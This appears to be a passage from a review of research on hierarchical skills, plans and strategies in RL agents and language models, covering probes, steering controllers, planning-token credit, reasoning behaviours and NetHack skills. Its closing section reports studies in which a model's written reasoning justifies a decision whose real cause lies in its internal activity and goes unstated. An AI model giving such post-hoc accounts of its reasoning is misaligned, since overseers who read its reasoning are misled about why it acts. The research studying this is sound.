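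The model could have predicted the next action from local habits alone, so Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether it also tracked the subgoal. In the grid world, they trained a probe on the activity after each of the model's six layers. The four subgoals occur equally often in the list of training tasks, so guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. The probes' accuracy rose from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent from the middle layers onwards. It also improved as the model saw more of the expert's route, which makes sense because the first step towards one colour may also be a step towards another.

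They then tested whether the model used this information. If e is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at some layer, they changed it at each step by

$$e \leftarrow e + Ue$$

where U is a table of numbers called a controller. They trained one controller for each subgoal and left the model's own weights alone. By switching on the controllers in the right order, they could make the model complete tasks with subgoals in new orders. In the grid world, the new task had six subgoals instead of three. It succeeded often, without any retraining.

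Controllers worked best when inserted near the middle of the model. They worked less well close to the output, even though probes could still read the subgoal there. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the model turns a subgoal into a specific action over several layers. Much of this conversion may already be done by the last layers, so changing the subgoal there comes too late. A researcher with only the probe results might have picked a late layer as the place where the model represents its subgoals, and missed the layers where changing them has the greatest effect.

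### A network that learns when to switch

So far, the researchers had supplied the subgoals and decided when to switch between them. They next trained a second network, which they call a metacontroller, to do both without labels. It works in four stages:

1. It reads the first model's activity and proposes a code, which is a list of eight numbers.
2. A switch, β, decides how much of the new code to accept.
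3. The metacontroller turns the resulting code into a controller, U.
4. The controller changes the first model's activity, and the model predicts the next action.

At step t, the code in use is

$$z_t = \beta_t \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t) z_{t-1}$$

where z̃_t is the proposed code. When β is 0 the old code stays in force, and when β is 1 the new one replaces it. A run of zeros therefore keeps the same controller in place for many steps, much as an option keeps the same internal policy until it stops.

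Training reduces prediction error and does not use reward from the game. It also penalises codes that depart from a standard bell-shaped distribution, which limits how much information they can carry about the recording. A setting, α, controls the strength of this penalty. When the penalty is strong, the metacontroller does best by supplying information only when it greatly improves the predictions, such as when the expert sets off for a new colour.

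β stayed close to 0 most of the time and jumped close to 1 when the expert changed subgoals, although nothing in the training explicitly required switching to be rare or all-or-nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting division of the robot's recordings "essentially perfect". They show three recordings from each environment, in which the jumps line up with the true changes. Three recordings are too few to show how often the switch is early or late, but the result is impressive for the robot, because its joint movements give no obvious sign of where one subgoal ends.

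During this training, the metacontroller also has access to the whole recording, including what happens later, so it can time a switch well even if the first model could not have predicted the change. A well-timed switch shows that changing the controller once at that moment is an efficient way to make the model reproduce the rest of the expert's route.

How well the switches match the subgoals also depends on α, and an analyst who doesn't know the true subgoals would need another way to choose α. The researchers varied α and compared how much information the codes carried with how well the model predicted actions. With the first model frozen, a small increase in information produced a sudden improvement in prediction at the point where the switches began to match the subgoals. An analyst could choose α by looking for such a jump.

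When they instead trained both networks together from scratch, the jump disappeared. For most values of α, the metacontroller switched only once, at the start of the recording. The metacontroller has the same design in both cases, so the design alone does not produce the subgoals. This is the best evidence in the study that the first model had already organised its activity in a way that suits subgoals.

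Kobayashi and colleagues also tested individual codes in the robot environment. They collected codes that were active when the robot reached a certain colour, then switched one on at step 30 of a new episode, when the robot might be heading elsewhere. The robot reached the intended colour in 36 per cent of episodes, up from 23 per cent. In another test, they tried to use a code to send the robot from one colour straight to another that had never followed it in training, and success rose from 10 to 24 per cent.

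Both changes are in the predicted direction and hard to explain as damage, since random damage would rarely improve a four-legged robot's aim. The same codes also worked in new layouts and at new times, as a reusable skill should. But the robot still missed its target in most episodes. The researchers collected the codes by a noisy method, so these figures may understate how well the codes can work.

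Reinforcement learning was then used to train a new policy that chose codes instead of primitive actions and earned a reward only for completing a whole task. The first model would have succeeded about once in a million attempts by sampling its own actions. The policy that chose codes learned to succeed often, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model still failed after a million episodes. A version that had to choose a new code at every step began fairly well but did not learn from its successes, which suggests that long-lasting codes helped with learning as well as exploration.

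These results show that an outside network can use the first model's activity to steer it from subgoal to subgoal, but they do not establish that the model contains a hierarchy. The explicit switch is part of the metacontroller, and the model may have nothing like it when it runs alone. The model learned the subgoal structure without labels, but that structure was already in its training data, which the researchers had generated from experts who visited colours in a set order.

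Most importantly for agents, the model that Kobayashi and colleagues examined learned by imitation. It learned only to predict recordings of experts, although some of those experts had learned by reinforcement learning. An agent that learns from reward has no expert's subgoals to infer, and could solve the same tasks with a different internal organisation.

### Plans in agents that play Sokoban

Kobayashi and colleagues cite two studies of recurrent agents that learned the puzzle game Sokoban entirely by reinforcement learning (Bush and colleagues, 2025; Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024). In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, both studies found that training had produced planning subroutines that unfold over several time steps, like the goal-reaching behaviour of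 their own model. If so, reinforcement learning can produce internal units longer than a single action without an expert's recordings to copy.

As in ForageWorld, a probe that predicts an agent's moves does not prove that the agent has a plan, since the walls may leave only one route to a box. A better test would use a puzzle with two equally short routes, one on each side of a wall. If a probe could predict the agent's route from the hidden state several steps before the routes diverged, the hidden state would at least contain information about the agent's later choice.

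Researchers could then write the pattern for the right-hand route into an agent that was about to go left. An agent that acts on a stored plan should go right and adjust its later moves so that it still pushes the box to its target. If the agent instead turned right once and then got stuck, the change would have affected its next action but not a plan.

Passing these tests would not show that an agent has a strategy, because a plan covers only one puzzle. The agent could follow a stored plan in every puzzle but choose its plans by a poor rule, such as always starting with the nearest box. To find a strategy, researchers would have to vary the puzzles and identify what in the network determines which plan the agent chooses.

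## Levels of behaviour in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. Researchers can therefore treat the model as an agent with a flat policy, in which the state is the text so far and the primitive action is a token. In one common form of training, the model writes out its reasoning on a maths or programming problem and earns a reward only if a program finds the final answer correct.

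Unlike game-playing agents, language models learn to predict a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so they may start with patterns that a game-playing agent would have to discover. They also produce sentences about their own behaviour, such as "let's try a different approach", which seem to make it unnecessary for an observer to infer a strategy.

### A short coding transcript

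The candidate levels are the token, the sentence or tool call, the subtask and the overall approach. A tool call is text that makes another program do something, such as run a test. In this invented transcript, an agent repairs a function that checks whether a year is a leap year.

| Step | Agent's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'll reproduce the failure first." | None |
| 2 | Tool call: run the tests | The test for 1900 fails |
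| 3 | Tool call: open the file | The function appears |
| 4 | "It ignores the rule for centuries." | None |
| 5 | Tool call: edit the file | The function changes |
| 6 | Tool call: run the tests | All tests pass |

The interface sets the boundaries of tokens and tool calls, since the vocabulary determines what counts as a token and the software that runs the agent must detect where each tool call begins and ends. Punctuation marks the boundaries of sentences, but finishing a sentence has no effect on the outside world.

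Dividing the steps into subtasks requires an analyst's judgement. Steps 2 and 6 are the same tool call, but step 2 reproduces the fault and step 6 checks the repair. An analyst could treat the edit and the final test as one subtask or two. To show that the agent's overall approach is to reproduce a fault before changing any code, the analyst also needs evidence from other tasks.

An analyst's rules for classifying behaviour can hide a whole level of it. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) sorted 13,620 turns by coding agents into phases and found almost no planning. The paper attributes this mainly to its own rules, which assigned any turn that mixed planning with a tool call to another phase.

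### Planning phrases and execution tokens

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, divide the tokens in a model's solutions to maths problems into planning tokens and execution tokens. They find the planning tokens in three steps:

1. Extract every phrase of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions, and group phrases with similar meanings.
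2. Count how many solutions contain at least one phrase from each group.
3. Keep the 20 per cent of groups that occur in the most solutions.

Every token in one of the remaining phrases counts as planning, and every other token as execution.

The researchers tracked these tokens while training eight models, some of which also accept images, and described two overlapping phases. At first, the models rapidly became more confident in their execution tokens, which the researchers interpret as mastering calculation and formatting. Later, the planning phrases became more varied, while solutions got longer and more accurate. The researchers measured this variety as entropy, using each phrase's share of all planning phrases in place of the share of time an agent spends in each room.

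The pattern has many exceptions. The first phase was brief or absent in four of the eight models. In another, a Llama model, variety did not rise sharply after the first phase, and performance stagnated and then declined.

The phrase list guarantees that the analysis will find two kinds of token, but not that they will change at different times, so the curves are evidence of a real change in the text. Whether that change is in planning depends on whether the listed phrases guide solutions, and the procedure selects them only for being common. *STRIDE* (2026) found that correct and incorrect solutions share many of their most frequent tokens, so frequency does not show that a phrase helps.

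Wang and colleagues' published list of planning phrases also includes "but", "so" and "now", which are shorter than the procedure allows. They give "so we add 5 to both sides" as an example of execution, even though it begins with "so".

Words such as "so" and "wait" can raise the measured variety of a model's planning phrases without any new strategy. Suppose that "so" makes up 70 per cent of these phrases, while "but", "now" and "wait" make up 10 per cent each. The entropy is 1.36 bits. If the model later uses all four equally often, the entropy rises to 2 bits, though the model may still be solving problems in the same way.

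The researchers removed 30 per cent of the phrases at random and found that the entropy curves kept the same shape. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few particular phrases, but the remaining 70 per cent were chosen in the same way, so they would share any selection bias. A better control would be a list of equally common phrases unrelated to planning, such as "is equal to". If their variety rose too, the second phase would not be specific to planning.

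*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that such phases are hard to check in ordinary language, and uses an artificial grammar instead. A model simplifies strings of letters using known rules, so a program can check whether each step applies one rule, combines several in sequence, applies several in parallel or is invalid. The levels are defined by how rules are combined, so no one has to judge what a phrase means.

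### Extra credit for planning

Wang and colleagues also used their list in training. A standard method called GRPO samples several solutions to each problem and gives every token in a solution the same credit, A, which is the solution's reward minus the group's average. Their method, HICRA, changes the credit for planning tokens to

$$A + 0.2\,|A|$$

If two solutions out of eight are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. Planning tokens in the correct solutions then receive a credit of 0.90 instead of 0.75, and those in the incorrect solutions receive −0.20 instead of −0.25.

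The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two of the six maths tests.

| Model | Test | Before training | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| | Minerva | 45.2 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 9.4 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| | Minerva | 28.3 | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| | Minerva | 20.9 | 27.2 | 25.8 |

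HICRA did better than GRPO on nearly every test with the Qwen models, but its results with Llama were mixed. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a rival method that uses no phrase list matched HICRA on four tests and beat it on one.

The gains suggest that the listed phrases are useful places to concentrate training, at least for Qwen. They don't show that the phrases are plans, because HICRA also encourages the phrases regardless of whether they help. If all eight solutions in the example used a phrase once, GRPO's credits for it would sum to zero, but HICRA's would sum to 2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20, or 0.6. The model would learn to use the phrase more even though it occurred equally often in right and wrong answers.

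### Phrases and approaches

A model's phrases can become more varied without its approaches becoming more varied. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 240 questions to compare a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 responses to each question. A language model extracted the overall approach from each response, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. After training, the model used fewer distinct approaches per question, although some had not appeared in its 16 earlier responses to the same question. Wang and colleagues studied different models and training, so the two results can both be true. An observer who counted only phrases could still miss a narrowing of approaches.

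A single token can also affect everything that follows. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), forcing a model that had not had reinforcement learning to begin its answers with "Alright" was enough to recover 35 per cent of the improvement that reinforcement learning produces. "Alright" is on the list of planning phrases, but it doesn't state a plan. It may lead the model to work in a careful style that it had learned from human writing. Like a checkmating move, the token has large consequences but is not a strategy.

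### Four reasoning behaviours

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, started from behaviours that human problem-solvers use, instead of searching for common phrases:

- **Verification** is checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking** is abandoning an approach that is failing.
- **Subgoal setting** is breaking a problem into smaller steps.
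- **Backward chaining** is working back from the desired result.

Two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. With the same training, Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama about 30 per cent. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the solutions and counted how often each of the four behaviours occurred. Qwen had shown all four more often than Llama before training began.

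Two models can differ in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence that the behaviours caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's behaviours directly, by first training it on 1,000 examples of backtracking, alone or with other behaviours, written by a third model. Reinforcement learning then improved Llama about as much as Qwen. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked equally well, while placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent. These controls make it unlikely that longer answers or correct examples explain the improvement.

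The examples all came from Countdown, so the researchers also trained Llama on more general data from mathematical web pages. Llama caught up with Qwen when the pages were rich in the four behaviours, but improved little when they contained few.

The counts still depend on wording. Early in training, Qwen would write that a result was too high. Later, it tried one solution after another without comment until it found the right one. It was presumably still checking its results, but a program that looks for written checks would record less verification.

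Counting behaviours also does not show when a model uses each one. *Select and Improve* (2026) provides better evidence of how a model selects between behaviours. It first taught a model to reason both forwards and backwards on arithmetic problems, choosing between the two at random. Forward reasoning suited problems that asked for a result, and backward reasoning suited those that asked for a missing input. Reinforcement learning then quickly taught the model to match the method to the problem.

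### Inferring choices from finished code

Finished programs usually leave out the reasoning behind them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, try to recover it by treating each line of code as an action and the programmer's unstated intention as a hidden choice, z, that may cover several lines. They model these choices on options. Their method, RA3, lets a language model insert a comment before any line, such as "create the queue", or continue without one. At line t, the model earns

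$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z_t) - c$$

where a_t is the programmer's actual line, s_t is the code so far, and the model pays the penalty c only if it has just written a new comment. A comment is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the programmer's next few lines sufficiently more predictable. If it raises their probability from 50 to 60 per cent, the gain is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, which is more than the standard penalty of 0.05. The researchers then train the model on the code with the comments included, and repeat both stages.

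The experiment compared RA3 with ordinary training on the same code. The scores are the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on four programming tests.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training | RA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 37.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 |

The models trained with RA3 also learned faster in later reinforcement learning. The advantage over ordinary training was much smaller for the largest model, at 1.2 points.

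The penalty largely determines how long the inferred units are. When it was very small, the model wrote a comment before nearly every line. At 0.05 it commented on fewer than 40 per cent of lines, and at 0.2 it wrote no comments. The model can't copy the next line into a comment, because it writes the comment before seeing that line. But a comment such as "create the queue", followed by one line that creates a queue, is a prediction at the same level as the code and doesn't describe a larger unit. The results show that the comments help a model learn to program, but they don't show that the comments match what the programmers had in mind.

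### Skills that the interface records

Researchers can build skills into an agent's interface instead of inferring them from its behaviour. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, gave language models 78 skills for playing NetHack, such as "explore" and "fight_melee". Each skill is a hand-written program that works as an option. Some agents could use only the game's basic commands, some only the skills, and some both.

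Across 14 models without further training, agents playing NetHack reached an average dungeon level of 1.19 with basic commands, 2.88 with skills and 2.79 with both. After the researchers trained two models by reinforcement learning, the average level rose from about 1.1 to 1.5 with basic commands and from about 2.5 to 5.2 with skills. Each agent had the same number of decisions, so agents with skills could experience far more of the game. The skills also contained knowledge of NetHack from the people who wrote them.

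As with other built-in options, the log shows which skill is running. A language agent in a game has two kinds of primitive action, the model's tokens and the game's key presses. A few tokens that name a skill can produce dozens of key presses.

The approach still needs an analyst. Agents also do not always stay at the level of skills. In one game, a guard demanded that an agent drop its gold, but the agent had no skill for doing so. It tried several skills that didn't help, then used basic commands to drop the gold and walk out, and afterwards went back to "explore".

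### Stated and actual strategies

An agent's account of its strategy may be wrong even when its actions fit it. The agent in the coding transcript said it would reproduce the failure and then did so, but it might run the tests first in every task, whatever it writes. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by coding agents and found that agents without an explicit plan fall back on workflows learned in training.

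Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether models that reason in text decide to call a tool before or after they write their reasoning. A probe could predict the decision from the model's internal activity, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. They then shifted this activity in the direction associated with the opposite decision, which reversed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the behaviour reversed, the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of arguing against it.

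In the reversed cases, the reasoning gave a plausible explanation that left out the actual cause. However, a decision about one tool call is much simpler than a strategy. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports some success in predicting a reasoning model's final answer, but little success in changing it by a similar method.

Written reasoning can also influence what an agent does, because each sentence becomes part of the text the model reads next. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that giving coding agents a standard plan helped them fix more faults, and that a poor plan was worse than none. The researchers supplied those plans, so the result shows that agents can respond to a written plan but does not establish that their own plans govern their behaviour.

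Researchers could test this in the coding transcript by replacing the first sentence with "I'll edit the function first" and running the agent from that point many times. They should also try a neutral sentence of the same length, since *Why2Speak* (2026) found that merely disrupting the format of a model's reasoning can change its decisions. Suppose the agent runs the tests first in 90 per cent of runs with the original sentence and 88 per cent with the neutral one. If the figure falls to 30 per cent with the sentence about editing first, the stated plan affects what the agent does next. If it stays near 90 per cent, the agent's habit of testing first does not depend on the stated plan.
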